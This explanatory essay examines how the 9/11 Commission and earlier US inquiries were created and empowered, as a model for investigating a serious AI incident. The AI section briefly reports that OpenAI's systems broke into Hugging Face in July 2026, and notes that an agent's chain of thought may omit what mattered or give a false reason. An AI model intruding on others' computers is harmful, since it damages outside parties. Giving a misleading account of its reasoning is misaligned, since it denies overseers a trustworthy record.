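# The 9/11 Commission as a model for investigating a serious AI incident

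## What a statutory commission is and how earlier ones were set up

The National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States, better known as the 9/11 Commission, was a temporary body of five Republicans and five Democrats that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001. Congress created it by law in November 2002. It published a unanimous report in July 2004 and then dissolved. The report became the standard account of the attacks, and politicians have since asked for a "9/11-style" commission after many national shocks. Andy Wright called these requests "a standard refrain" when introducing a 2021 survey of such bodies for the legal website Just Security.

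Presidents and Congress have used commissions to investigate technical disasters and private companies before, though an accident involving artificial intelligence (AI) would be an unfamiliar subject for one. Most of the evidence would be held by one private company, and even its engineers might not know why their system acted as it did. How well those earlier inquiries went depended a good deal on the legal texts that created them, which set who served on them, what they could demand and how long they had.

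### The definition

US law does not define a congressional commission. The usual definition comes from *Congressional Commissions* (2026) by the Congressional Research Service, the research office that works for Congress. It has five criteria: Congress establishes the body, the body is temporary, its role is advisory or commemorative, members of Congress appoint some or all of its members, and it reports to Congress. A statutory commission is a body that meets these criteria and that Congress creates by law to investigate or advise.

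A body's name does not reliably show whether it is a statutory commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses power reactors, fails two of the tests because it is permanent and can give orders to companies. Some bodies that pass all five are called boards, panels or task forces. The advisory test matters most in practice. A statutory commission can find facts and recommend changes, but it cannot reorganize an agency, fine a company or prosecute anyone, and Congress can ignore its recommendations.

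Congress has established more than 170 of these commissions since 1989, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some are commemorative, such as the one for Abraham Lincoln's bicentennial. The great majority are policy commissions, which either study a general problem, such as motor fuel tax enforcement, or investigate a particular event. In *Necessary and Proper* (2017), the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight counted over 100 policy or investigative commissions between 1989 and 2017. It classed only seven as investigative, meaning that Congress had given them powers such as the subpoena, a court-enforceable order to testify or hand over documents. While people will usually talk to a commission that is studying fuel taxes, investigators may need these powers because people whose own conduct is under examination have reasons not to talk.

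Congress may give such work to outsiders because commissioners can spend longer on one subject than legislators can, bring expertise that Congress lacks, and take on a subject that falls under the jurisdiction of several committees. A panel with members from both parties may also be more credible. Critics answer that legislators use commissions to avoid blame for hard decisions, that commissioners are not accountable to voters, and that money is wasted on reports nobody acts on. Both descriptions fit some commissions, and the wording of the founding law has some effect on which will fit a new one.

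The statute creating a commission normally sets out its mandate, meaning the questions and powers it is given, along with its funding and the rules for appointments. It also includes a sunset, the date or event at which the commission and its powers end. Straus (2022), in *Designing Congressional Commissions*, found that deadlines for the final report ranged from under six months to three years or more. He also warned that appointing members, hiring staff and finding offices can take six months or longer after the law passes. If Congress sets the report deadline as a calendar date, any delay at the start shortens the investigation. Counting from the first meeting instead preserves the time for investigating, but the public waits longer for the report.

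### Other kinds of inquiry

In public debate, people often confuse statutory commissions with three other bodies that do similar work. A presidential commission is a temporary panel that a president sets up. A select committee is a temporary committee of sitting members of Congress. A permanent investigation board is an agency that investigates every accident of a particular kind. The best-known American example is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which covers aircraft and other transport.

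| Body | Who creates it | Who sits on it | What it can compel | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory commission | Congress, by a law that needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto | Mostly outside experts and former officials; leaders in Congress choose some or all of them | Whatever its law allows; few have subpoena power | At the sunset in its law, often a set time after the final report |
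| Presidential commission | The president, by executive order | People whom the president picks | Nothing from private parties, unless Congress adds subpoena power by law | On the terms of the order |
| Select committee | Usually one chamber of Congress, by its own resolution | Sitting members of that chamber | Testimony and documents, if the resolution grants subpoena power | Often with the session or the two-year Congress |
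| Permanent investigation board | Congress, by law | Full-time members; for the NTSB, the president nominates them and the Senate confirms them | Testimony, documents and physical evidence, under standing powers | It has no end date |

A president can set up a commission quickly but also picks its members, which is a problem if the White House was involved in the events under investigation. The Project On Government Oversight cites a 1970s commission on the activities of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) inside the United States. The CIA's director at the time accused the commission of being close to the White House and said its purpose was to head off a full investigation by Congress. A statutory commission avoids that problem, but a hostile president can veto the law that would create it.

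The president cannot veto the creation of a select committee. The National Archives' *JFK Assassination Records* reproduces a House resolution that provided for a select committee on the deaths of John F. Kennedy and Martin Luther King, with power to subpoena witnesses and papers and to sit "during the present Congress." But the members of a select committee are serving politicians who face elections, and the committee may not outlast the Congress that set it up.

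The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), by contrast, already exists when an accident happens. Its investigators don't have to win a political fight to open an inquiry, and they have done the job before. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created in 2009, compared its task to the NTSB's, which it described as investigating accidents "so that knowledge of the probable causes can help avoid future accidents." But a commission like the one on 9/11 also has to give a broad verdict on government policy, which nobody asks of such a board.

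### Acts and joint resolutions

Congress created the 9/11 Commission by an ordinary act, in Title VI of the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2003 (Public Law 107-306). Some accounts incorrectly state that it used a joint resolution.

The mistake makes no legal difference, because a joint resolution is a law too. According to Hudiburg (2025), in *Bills, Resolutions, Nominations, and Treaties*, both chambers must pass a bill or a joint resolution in identical form, and then the president must approve it or Congress must override a veto. The only exception is a joint resolution proposing a constitutional amendment, which does not go to the president. Congress tends to use joint resolutions for narrower business, but a former Senate parliamentarian whom Hudiburg quotes thought their contents had often become indistinguishable from those of bills. The U.S. House of Representatives,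 in *Bills & Resolutions*, also sees "little practical difference" between the two.

A joint resolution can make law, but its name is easily confused with those of two weaker instruments that cannot. A concurrent resolution needs the approval of both chambers, and a simple resolution needs the approval of only one. A chamber can set up a select committee by simple resolution because it is only organizing its own work, but it could not give a commission of outsiders an enforceable mandate that way. A proposal for an AI commission "by joint resolution" is therefore a proposal for a law, which needs votes in both chambers and normally the president's signature.

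In an older type of inquiry, the president created a commission and Congress then gave it more powers by joint resolution. President Lyndon Johnson set up the Warren Commission on the assassination of President Kennedy by executive order on November 29, 1963. Chief Justice Earl Warren chaired it, and according to the National Archives its members included legislators from both parties, among them the Democrat Hale Boggs and the Republican Gerald Ford. An executive order can instruct federal agencies but cannot oblige a private citizen to testify. Congress gave the commission that power in a joint resolution, *Public Law 88-202* (1963), which passed the Senate on December 9 and the House on December 10 and became law on December 13.

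Any inquiry with reluctant witnesses faces the choices Congress made in that resolution. The commission could subpoena testimony and "any evidence that relates to any matter under investigation." If somebody refused, the commission could ask a federal court for an order, and the court could punish disobedience as contempt. Congress put finding out what happened ahead of punishing the people who testified, so witnesses could not stay silent on the ground that their answers might incriminate them. In return, nobody could prosecute them, except for perjury, over the matters on which they had claimed that privilege and then had to testify.

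Congress used the same device again for the commission on civil disorders in *S.J. Res. 98* (1967), for the commission on the causes of violence in *H.J. Res. 1298* (1968) and for the commission on campus unrest in *H.J. Res. 1284*. President Ronald Reagan created a commission on organized crime in July 1983, but Congress did not give it the power to compel testimony until almost a year later, in *Public Law 98-368* (1984). In *Proposed Legislation to Grant Additional Power to the President's Commission*, the Justice Department had found no constitutional obstacle to giving that commission subpoena power, but it advised against letting the commission hold people in contempt or grant immunity on its own authority. Under the Warren model, too, a commission has to go to court when someone refuses to comply, and a commission with a fixed end date may not have time for that.

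### How rarely Congress grants subpoena power

The law that creates a statutory commission can also give it subpoena power, but most do not. Straus lists 12 commissions that received the power between 1989 and 2021. Congress created 168 commissions from 1989 to 2020, so the share is about 7 percent. (The survey that Wright introduced gives an older figure of nine for the Congresses from 1989 to the start of 2019, a period for which Straus lists 11.) Straus's list includes the 9/11 Commission, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, and commissions on gambling, prison rape, the restructuring of the Internal Revenue Service and the state of American Olympic sport, so whether a commission gets subpoena power is only loosely related to how serious its subject is.

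In Straus's reading, legislators hesitate to give commissions subpoena power for two main reasons. Commissioners are private citizens who never face an election, so they have less reason to be careful with a coercive power. One party's appointees might also use subpoenas against the other party. Congress has addressed the first concern by limiting the power. The gambling commission, for example, could subpoena documents but could not force anyone to testify. Congress has addressed the second by preventing either party's appointees from issuing a subpoena alone.

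The law creating a commission without subpoena power still commonly entitles it to information from federal agencies, although Straus points out that the law usually provides no way to enforce this. Congress merely instructed the commission on wartime contracting in Iraq and Afghanistan to report to the relevant committees and investigative authorities if it could not get the information it needed. Agencies at least depend on Congress for their budgets, but private companies do not, so an inquiry without subpoena power can do little more than ask a company for its internal records.

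### Three Mile Island, 1979

The Three Mile Island inquiry is the nearest early parallel to an AI case, because it concerned a technical accident at a private company whose regulator was also under suspicion. On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open in the second reactor at the plant, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency water supply, and part of the reactor core melted. Metropolitan Edison, one of the electricity companies that owned the plant, ran it.

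Two weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, President Jimmy Carter's *Executive Order 12130* (1979) created a commission of up to twelve people from outside the executive branch. The commission was to produce a technical assessment of the accident and its causes, and to examine the utility's role, the conduct of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the emergency response and the quality of the information that reached the public. The commissioners had six months from their first meeting to report, and the commission was to end two months after that.

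Carter could and did direct executive agencies to help, but for the first six weeks the commission could not compel the utility to cooperate. Congress then passed *Public Law 96-12* (1979), another joint resolution, which closely followed the Warren resolution but made two changes to suit a technical accident. The commission could subpoena the NRC, which the resolution names, as well as private persons. It could also order an inspection of the plant, which a court could enforce if the Attorney General applied, so investigators did not have to rely on the owner's description.

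John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, chaired the commission on the Three Mile Island accident. Its other members included the governor of Arizona, the honorary chairman of Texas Instruments and a professor of journalism. The staff did much of the technical work. According to an appendix to *Account of the Accident* (President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, 1979), it grew to more than 60 full-time people, including engineers, physicians, sociologists and lawyers, many of them from government agencies. A former NASA official directed the technical side. The staff took more than 150 depositions (sworn testimony outside a hearing), read hundreds of thousands of pages, ran their own technical analyses and had national laboratories supply computer analyses of the accident. The commissioners held only 12 days of public hearings. The work was hurried,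 and successors took over from both the chief counsel and the technical director before the end of July.

The report, published in October 1979, concluded that the main problems were human. The commissioners judged that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor, but they found failures in the operators' training, the utility's management and the regulator's practices. An inquiry with a purely technical mandate would probably not have investigated beyond the valve.

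The scare over the hydrogen bubble illustrates what the commissioners meant. In the days after the accident, NRC officials feared that hydrogen inside the reactor would mix with oxygen and explode. Roger Mattson, who directed systems safety there, had estimates from four sources that oxygen was forming. An engineer at the reactor's designer, Babcock & Wilcox, had concluded that no excess oxygen was forming, and word of this went to the NRC on Thursday night but never reached Mattson. On Sunday he and a colleague, Victor Stello, who correctly thought the calculation was wrong, were still arguing about the danger in an airport hangar minutes before Carter landed to visit the plant. When the agency's spokesman met reporters on Monday, he called the estimates "too conservative" and never said outright that the NRC had made a mistake. Mattson did not concede until a commission hearing in August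 that the NRC could have known at the time that there was no real danger of explosion. He was being questioned by Thomas Pigford, a commissioner and nuclear engineer.

Senator Gary Hart, who chaired the Senate's subcommittee on nuclear regulation, praised the report for its candor and independence at a joint congressional hearing. His praise is some evidence that a presidential commission can be independent of the White House, even when the president appoints all of its members, as Carter did. But Carter's staff had not been running the reactor, so he had less to fear from the findings than a president whose own staff were under investigation.

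### What a serious AI incident is

A serious AI incident has no settled definition, but a workable one is an event in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, grave harm to people outside the company that made it. The harm might be deaths, a disabled power network, or a large intrusion into others' computers, as when OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. A chatbot's wrong answer would not normally qualify. A person may have used the system to do the damage, or the system may have done something nobody asked for. Near misses should count because a failure can be serious even when it does little harm. Little radiation escaped at Three Mile Island, but the failure was serious enough to merit a presidential commission.

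The developer is the company that trains and runs the AI model involved. Training is an automatic process that adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The weights make up the trained model, but reading them does not tell an engineer why the model did a particular thing, as reading an ordinary program often would. Kemeny's staff could not repeat the reactor accident to test an explanation, but investigators with the weights could run the model again in much the same situation and watch what it does, provided that the developer has kept the right version and the investigators can reconstruct the conditions.

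Many recent AI systems are agents, models that use software tools over many steps to take actions such as running commands, opening websites, and writing and sending messages. An agent leaves a transcript, the stored record of its reasoning, messages and actions. The transcript includes the chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before it acts or answers. This is the closest thing an investigator has to a witness statement, and like one, it may leave out what mattered or give a false reason. The developer usually stores the transcripts on its own computers, alongside the model's weights, and decides how long to keep them unless a law or court order restricts that choice.

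## How Congress created the 9/11 Commission, 2001–2002

President George W. Bush signed the law that created the 9/11 Commission on November 27, 2002, 442 days after the attacks. Earlier presidents had moved much faster. Johnson set up the Warren Commission one week after Kennedy's assassination, and Franklin Roosevelt ordered the first inquiry into Pearl Harbor 11 days after the attack. Both used executive orders. For most of 2002 Bush did not want an outside inquiry, so its supporters had to get a bill through both chambers and then bargain for his signature.

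### The first bills

On October 5, 2001, less than a month after the attacks, the House added a provision creating a commission to the annual bill that authorizes spending on the intelligence agencies (Best, *The Intelligence Community and 9/11*, 2002). The Senate's version had no similar provision, and the negotiators who reconciled the two bills dropped it.

The main Senate sponsors were Joseph Lieberman, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired the Committee on Governmental Affairs, and John McCain, an Arizona Republican. They wrote to Bush in November 2001 inviting him to work with them on a bill. Lieberman later told the Senate that they never heard back (Congressional Record, 2002). They introduced their bill, S. 1867, on December 20.

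In February 2002, Lieberman's committee heard from four witnesses who had served on earlier national security commissions, and all four supported the bill. The committee's report, *To Establish the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States* (2002), quotes one of them at length, the Columbia University political scientist Richard Betts. Betts expected many rival explanations of the attacks over the following years and thought the country needed one that people would believe. He said this required investigators with access to all the relevant information and no interest in scoring political points.

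Betts also wanted fewer people to choose the commissioners, which he thought would make a balanced panel more likely. The bill as introduced let the chairmen of ten congressional committees each name one. The committee limited the chairmen to nominating candidates, from whom the Speaker of the House and the Senate majority leader would pick ten. The president would name four more members, for a total of 14, and choose the commission's chairman, who could issue subpoenas without anyone else's approval.

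The committee approved the bill by voice vote on March 21, without dissent from the members present. Fred Thompson of Tennessee, its senior Republican, voted to send the bill to the full Senate but disliked the mandate, which ranged from intelligence and diplomacy to border control, terrorist finance and airline security. He wrote that such a broad inquiry would produce a report that "merely skims the surface." He preferred a commission on intelligence failures alone, or several narrow ones. His objection had some force, since the bill provided only $3 million. But an inquiry into intelligence alone was already under way, and its troubles during 2002 persuaded doubtful senators more than anything in the committee's report did.

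### The Joint Inquiry

On February 14, 2002, the leaders of the House and Senate intelligence committees announced that they would investigate the attacks together. Their investigation, known as the Joint Inquiry, covered only the intelligence agencies. In March, Nancy Pelosi, the top Democrat on the House committee, told colleagues that the inquiry would not cover the subject fully and that Congress might at some point need an outside body to examine the whole government.

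The inquiry also had little time. The Levin Center's *Portrait in Oversight* (2022) explains that its charter required it to finish by January 2, 2003, because the membership of both committees would change with the new Congress. Its first staff director resigned in April amid controversy over his hiring, and his successor did not start until May. That left the staff of about 23 professionals roughly six months for substantive work.

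In September, Richard Shelby of Alabama, the top Republican on the Senate intelligence committee, described to the Senate how the agencies had treated the inquiry's investigators. Agency employees watched them work. Some agencies would not let them copy all the documents they read, or offered them supervisors who knew few details instead of the people involved. An agency might refuse to send a witness to a hearing, then agree, then refuse again at the last minute. With only one to three investigators assigned to each agency, the inquiry could not easily push back. Shelby thought the fixed end date had made things worse, calling deadlines "an invitation to stonewalling and foot-dragging." His account deserves weight because he belonged to the president's party and had opposed a commission three months earlier.

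In June the two committees suffered another embarrassment when classified information leaked and they invited the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which they were investigating, to look for the source. Arlen Specter, a Pennsylvania Republican, warned them in a letter that each side might go easy on the other.

In the Senate's September debate, Shelby, Specter and Jon Kyl of Arizona, another Republican on the intelligence committee, said they had changed their minds and would vote for a commission. Kyl had worried that a second investigation would burden agencies that were fighting a war, but the first would be over before the commission began, and he now doubted that it was addressing the fundamental questions. All three had concluded that Congress would not complete the investigation itself.

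### Why the White House objected

Bush gave his own reasons in Berlin on May 23, 2002. Reporters had recently learned of an intelligence briefing he had received on August 6, 2001, and Tom Daschle, the Democratic Senate majority leader, was calling for an outside investigation. According to the White House's *Remarks by President Bush and Chancellor Schroeder of Germany in Press Availability* (2002), Bush said he wanted Congress to examine the period before the attacks, but he thought the intelligence committees should do it because their members came from both parties and knew how to protect secrets and the means of collecting them. He added that the information given to a president needed protection and that "we're still at war."

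Best summarized the administration's other arguments. Long public hearings could become a media circus, and senior officials would have to answer the same requests for documents and testimony twice. The complaint about duplication was fair, and Kyl had shared it. The argument about secrecy was weaker. Two witnesses at Lieberman's hearing had sat on commissions that handled classified material and closed all their meetings to the public, and nobody suggested that those commissions had leaked.

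On September 20 the White House reversed itself and said it supported an independent commission, but it later objected to how the commission would be run. Government Executive's *White House opposes plan for independent Sept. 11 commission* (2002) reports two objections that the press secretary, Ari Fleischer, raised in October. The plan under discussion would have let five of the ten members issue a subpoena, so one party could do it alone, which Fleischer called "a formula for paralysis and politics." He also said that the president should choose the chairman, since leaders in Congress would be appointing everyone else.

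### The families' campaign

Relatives of the dead were the commission's most persistent advocates. Among the best known were Stephen Push, whose wife was on the plane that hit the Pentagon, and four widows from New Jersey, including Kristen Breitweiser and Mindy Kleinberg. They met repeatedly with Lieberman and other legislators and held a rally in June 2002. Kleinberg said at the rally that she wanted to be able to tell her three children their country was safe, but that she did not have answers.

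It is hard to measure how much difference the families made. Much of the evidence comes from speeches by the bill's sponsors, who had good reason to be gracious to bereaved people, but some comes from opponents. Ray LaHood, an Illinois Republican on the House intelligence committee, complained in November that the commission was "holding out a false hope" to the families and would not be able to answer their questions, which suggests that he saw them as a main reason for creating it. Thomas Kean, who became the commission's chairman, later doubted that it would have existed without the New Jersey widows. Bush's father had also set a precedent by appointing a commission on the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, after months of pressure from Congress and the victims' families.

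### Two votes and a broken agreement

The House acted first, voting 219–188 in the early hours of July 25, 2002, to add a commission to the new intelligence bill. Tim Roemer, an Indiana Democrat on the intelligence committee, proposed the amendment. The committee's chairman, Porter Goss, a Florida Republican, opposed it. Roemer's original text, printed in the Congressional Record three days earlier, gave the commission a mandate almost as broad as the Senate bill's. The version the House adopted covered only the intelligence agencies, possibly because a broader mandate would have intruded on other committees' jurisdiction and allowed a procedural challenge. It also reserved at least two of the commission's ten seats for victims' relatives or people they chose, but the final law did not.

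On September 24, four days after the White House changed its position, the Senate voted 90–8 to add the broader Lieberman–McCain commission to the bill creating the Department of Homeland Security. Trent Lott, the Republican leader, voted against it. The Senate's text now had the leaders of Congress appoint all ten members, and Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican who voted for it, said he was struck that the administration had no say in choosing them. That complaint led fairly directly to the dispute over the chairman.

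In October the leaders of the two intelligence committees seemed to have settled the differences between the chambers. Under their agreement, according to the families' *Commission Timeline*, the White House would choose one co-chairman and Democrats in Congress the other. Any five commissioners could issue a subpoena. The White House objected within hours, and the agreement collapsed.

Those involved disagreed about why. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Lawmakers Accuse Bush of 9/11 Deceit*, McCain said there had been a written agreement until the Republican leaders of the House intervened, and he believed the White House was behind this. Goss denied approving the agreement and said that several matters were still open, including whether the commission should investigate Congress as well as the agencies. Senate aides told the same newspaper, for *White House Seen Resisting Inquiry*,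 that Goss had never raised that matter before and had left the talks citing objections "above my pay grade." Push said he thought the White House feared what a commission might find. Fleischer insisted that Bush wanted a commission and that only the subpoena rule and the chairmanship stood in the way. The families held a candlelight vigil outside the White House.

### The bargain of November 14

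The commission's supporters had a practical advantage because their proposal was attached to a bill the administration needed. The bill, the intelligence authorization, covered an estimated $35 billion of spending for a fiscal year that had already begun, and the dispute was holding it up. But Fox News' *Deal Reached on Sept. 11 Inquiry Panel* reported that the White House told lawmakers Bush was ready to create a panel by executive order if they could not agree. He would have chosen its members, and it would have started without subpoena power. The threat undercut his argument from May that only the intelligence committees could be trusted with such sensitive material.

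Lieberman and McCain reached a deal with White House officials on Thursday, November 14. The president would name the chairman, and there would be no co-chairman. Subpoenas would need either six votes, rather than five, or the agreement of both the chairman and a vice chairman chosen by the Democrats. The commission would have 18 months, halfway between the 12 that the White House wanted and the 24 that lawmakers had proposed.

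In return, the sponsors got a promise, never written into the law, that McCain and Shelby would have to approve one of the five Republican appointees. Both had fought for the commission, so the sponsors could expect that member to join the five Democrats in voting for a subpoena when the evidence called for one, making six votes. According to Fox News, this informal agreement clinched the deal. Roemer told the House that night, according to the Congressional Record, that subpoena power was the "linchpin" of an independent inquiry and that the promised seat was crucial to it. Push was disappointed, saying that this was not the commission the families had in mind and that its independence would depend on the integrity of its members.

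The subpoena rule had become stricter at almost every stage since March. The White House gained a say in choosing the chair, lost it in the Senate's version, and then won full control of the choice.

| Version | Members and chairman | Who could issue a subpoena | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate committee bill, March 2002 | 14 members; the president names four and picks the chairman | The chairman alone, a subcommittee's chairman or a designated member | First report within six months of the first meeting, the last a year later |
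| Roemer's amendment as filed, July 2002 | Ten members, all named by leaders in Congress; they elect a chairman and vice chairman from different parties | The commission, with no special voting rule | First report within a year of the first meeting, the last six months later |
| Senate amendment, September 2002 | Ten members, all named by leaders in Congress | The chairman or the vice chairman, among others | 18 months |
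| October agreement | Ten members; the president names one co-chairman and Democrats in Congress the other | Any five members | Two years |
| Final law, November 2002 | Ten members; the president names the chairman and the Democrats' Senate leader the vice chairman | The chairman and vice chairman together, or any six members | 18 months from enactment |

The House took up the bill at 11:10 that night after recessing for about an hour, partly because aides could not find the official copy. LaHood, the main speaker against the commission, argued that ten outsiders could not learn the intelligence business in so short a time, called the plan a "blame game commission," and predicted a report shortly before the next presidential election. Leonard Boswell, an Iowa Democrat on the same committee, replied that members of Congress were too busy to go into the necessary depth. The bill passed 366–3,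 the Senate agreed to it, and Bush signed it 12 days later with some of the victims' relatives present.

### What Title VI provides

Congress created the commission in Title VI of the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2003*. The title has 11 short sections, and much of their wording comes from the previous winter's bills.

Section 601 places the commission in the legislative branch, outside the president's chain of command. Section 602 directs its ten members to report on the "facts and causes" of the attacks, evaluate the evidence that government agencies had gathered, and give a full account of how prepared the country was and how it responded at the time. They were also to build on other investigations without repeating them, and to recommend ways to prevent more attacks.

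Section 603 creates a commission of ten members. The president appoints the chairman, and the Senate Democratic leader appoints the vice chairman after consulting the House Democratic leader. Each party's leadership in each chamber appoints two of the other eight members. No more than five members may belong to one party, and no one who works for federal, state or local government may serve. In a nonbinding passage, Congress asked for nationally known people with experience in fields such as law enforcement, the armed services, intelligence and aviation.

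Congress had to rewrite this section after the elections of November 5. Earlier drafts gave three appointments to the majority in each chamber and two to the minority, which meant five for each party as long as Republicans controlled the House and Democrats the Senate. But Republicans won the Senate, so from January their leaders would have made six of the ten appointments. Title VI instead assigns the seats to the parties by name, so the balance doesn't depend on who controls Congress.

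Section 604 required the commission to investigate the relevant facts, laws and policies. These could cover intelligence, law enforcement, diplomacy, immigration, terrorist financing, aviation and anything else in "the public and private sectors" that the commission judged relevant. The list also included Congress's own oversight and allocation of resources. Neither the Senate committee's bill nor Roemer's amendment had listed this for investigation, although Roemer's had asked for recommendations on how Congress divides oversight among its committees. On intelligence, the commissioners first had to review the Joint Inquiry's findings. They could then investigate any subject that the Joint Inquiry had missed or left incomplete, or on which new information had emerged. Because the commissioners themselves decided whether a subject met one of these conditions, the restriction would rarely have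 stopped them.

Section 605 let the commission hold hearings, put witnesses under oath and subpoena testimony and documents from private companies as well as officials. If someone disobeyed a subpoena, the commission could ask a federal court to order compliance, as the Warren Commission could, or vote to refer the case to a federal prosecutor. A referral depended on the executive branch and was weaker than the usual procedure for contempt of Congress, because under Title VI the prosecutor "may" bring the case before a grand jury, while the ordinary statute makes it the prosecutor's duty.

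The act required federal agencies to supply information on request, but only "to the extent authorized by law," which left much room for argument. When he signed the act, Bush (2002) stated that the executive branch would interpret its provisions in line with his constitutional authority to withhold information. This covered information whose disclosure could harm national security or foreign relations, or reveal how the executive branch reaches its decisions. The commission's disputes with the White House over evidence in 2003 and 2004 were partly about that authority.

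Section 606 exempted the commission from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which normally requires advisory bodies to meet in public. The commission had to hold public hearings only "to the extent appropriate," but it had to publish a version of its reports.

The chairman appoints the staff director and other staff under section 607, in consultation with the vice chairman and under rules the commission agrees on. Roemer's draft would have required the two to appoint the director jointly. The change gave the chairman, whom the president appointed, more say over who would run the investigation day to day. The chairman could hire outside the civil service rules, bring in consultants and borrow federal employees at no charge. Section 608 allows commissioners to be paid a daily rate, which LaHood thought degraded the idea of a blue-ribbon panel.

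Section 609 required the agencies to provide security clearances "expeditiously," to the extent their existing procedures allowed, and barred anyone without a clearance from seeing classified material. Agencies under investigation could therefore affect how soon the investigators started work.

Section 610 required a final report within 18 months of enactment, or by May 27, 2004. The 18 months ran from the president's signature rather than the commission's first meeting. The commission would end 60 days after the report, and the commissioners could use that time to testify about their findings and distribute the report. The 18-month compromise put the report in the middle of the 2004 presidential campaign, as the negotiators almost certainly noticed. A 12-month deadline would have put it a year before the November election, and a two-year deadline a few weeks after it.

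Section 611 provides up to $3 million, taken from the intelligence budget. The House had authorized $1.6 million for the Joint Inquiry and the Senate a similar amount, so the commission had to investigate most of the government with about the same budget that Congress had given the Joint Inquiry to investigate the intelligence agencies alone. Congress later had to increase the funding and extend the deadline.

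### The voting arithmetic

The commission had five Republicans and five Democrats. Issuing a subpoena required either six votes or the joint agreement of the chairman and vice chairman, who came from different parties. Every subpoena therefore needed support from at least one member of each party. The chairman and vice chairman could issue one together even if the other eight members objected.

Under the same rule, either party could block a subpoena. If all five Republicans refused, including the chairman, the Democrats could not reach six votes, and the vice chairman would not have the chairman's agreement to issue one. Lieberman and McCain had wanted a threshold of five to prevent this. But a single defector would give the other side its sixth vote. The White House's rule therefore protected the White House from a subpoena that only Democrats supported, while the seat promised to McCain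 and Shelby made it less likely that Republicans would all oppose a reasonable one.

The final report had a similar threshold. Section 610 calls for findings and recommendations "agreed to by a majority of Commission members," which meant six of the ten. Either party could have published its own version of events by persuading one member of the other, even if the other four dissented. (The later commission on the financial crisis was split 6–4, so its larger side did not need to persuade anyone.) Title VI does not require unanimity, but the commissioners chose to seek it. The Senate committee's report had given them a reason to, listing strong agreement among members as one of the things that lead the public to accept a commission's conclusions.

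### The first chairmen and their replacements

At the signing ceremony, Bush named Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, as chairman. He called Kissinger one of the country's "most accomplished and respected public servants," according to the White House's *President Signs 911 Commission Bill* (2002). The Democrats chose George Mitchell, a former Senate majority leader, as vice chairman, but both men left within three weeks.

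Mitchell withdrew first, because he did not want to cut his ties to his law firm. Kissinger ran a consulting company, Kissinger Associates, that did not disclose its clients, and members of Congress insisted that he name them. Some of the New Jersey widows visited him at his Manhattan office, and one, Lorie Van Auken, later recalled asking whether he had any Saudi clients. (Most of the hijackers were Saudi citizens.) Kissinger resigned the next day, December 13, rather than disclose his clients.

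Title VI would not have kept either man off the commission. It bars serving officials but has no rule about private clients or business interests, so keeping them out depended on political pressure. The lack of such a rule could matter more in an AI inquiry, because some of the people who understand the technology best work for developers or advise them.

Lee Hamilton, a former Democratic congressman from Indiana, replaced Mitchell as vice chairman. Bush then appointed Kean, a Republican and former two-term governor of New Jersey, the home state of the widows who had questioned Kissinger. The other Republicans were Fred Fielding, a former White House counsel; Slade Gorton, a former senator; John Lehman, a former secretary of the Navy; and James Thompson, a former governor of Illinois. The other Democrats were Richard Ben-Veniste, a former Watergate prosecutor; Jamie Gorelick, a former deputy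 attorney general; Senator Max Cleland of Georgia, who had co-sponsored S. 1867; and Roemer. Cleland and Roemer were leaving Congress in January.

All ten commissioners came from politics, law or government. John Kemeny's commission on Three Mile Island had included a nuclear engineer who could question the regulator's experts about hydrogen chemistry, but Kean and Hamilton would have to rely on staff they hired for most of their technical knowledge.

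## How the 9/11 Commission obtained its evidence, 2003–2004

Kean became chairman in mid-December 2002 with $3 million and 17 months until the report was due. By July 2004 the commission and its staff had gone through more than 2.5 million pages of documents and interviewed more than 1,200 people in ten countries. They had also collected over 1,000 hours of audiotape, according to the report's *Notes*. The commissioners held 19 days of public hearings and heard 160 witnesses. The report's *Preface* concedes that they had not found every relevant document or spoken to everyone who knew something.

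KRDO quoted Slade Gorton, a Republican commissioner, as saying that the commission got everything it asked for, "but always after a lot of resistance and criticism." The commission spent much of 2003 dealing with that resistance. It did not get everything, however, and the commissioners learned of the one large exception only in 2007, three years after they had disbanded.

### Money, staff and time

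Early in 2003 the commission warned that its original $3 million would not pay for a thorough review and asked for $11 million more. The White House offered $9 million, but Congress granted the full request, according to AP's *9/11 Panel Includes Historians, Analysts*. Another $1 million in 2004 brought the total to $15 million.

An inquiry's work is mostly reading and interviewing, so it depends heavily on the number of staff. AP counted 53 in 2003, and the 9/11 Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About the 9-11 Commission* put the number at nearly 80 by the following spring. Philip Zelikow, a historian, directed the staff, which included former prosecutors, a former deputy director of intelligence at the CIA, a former FBI supervisor and five people who had worked on the Joint Inquiry. They worked in teams, each covering one part of the mandate, such as terrorist financing, border security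 or aviation. Kevin Shaeffer, a Navy lieutenant who had suffered burns over 42 percent of his body at the Pentagon, joined the team studying the emergency response.

The commission had more trouble getting extra time than extra money. By early 2004, disputes over documents had put it behind schedule, and it asked for two more months. Bush supported the request, but Dennis Hastert, the Republican Speaker of the House, did not. Hastert's spokesman said the Speaker wanted the recommendations soon and did not want the report to become "fodder for the presidential campaign," according to CBS News' *9-11 Panel Won't Get Extension*. The commission's spokesman, Al Felzenberg, said it would "cut whatever corners we can." Kristen Breitweiser, one of the New Jersey widows, said the clash with the election was not the families' fault, since Bush could have set up a commission the day after the attacks.

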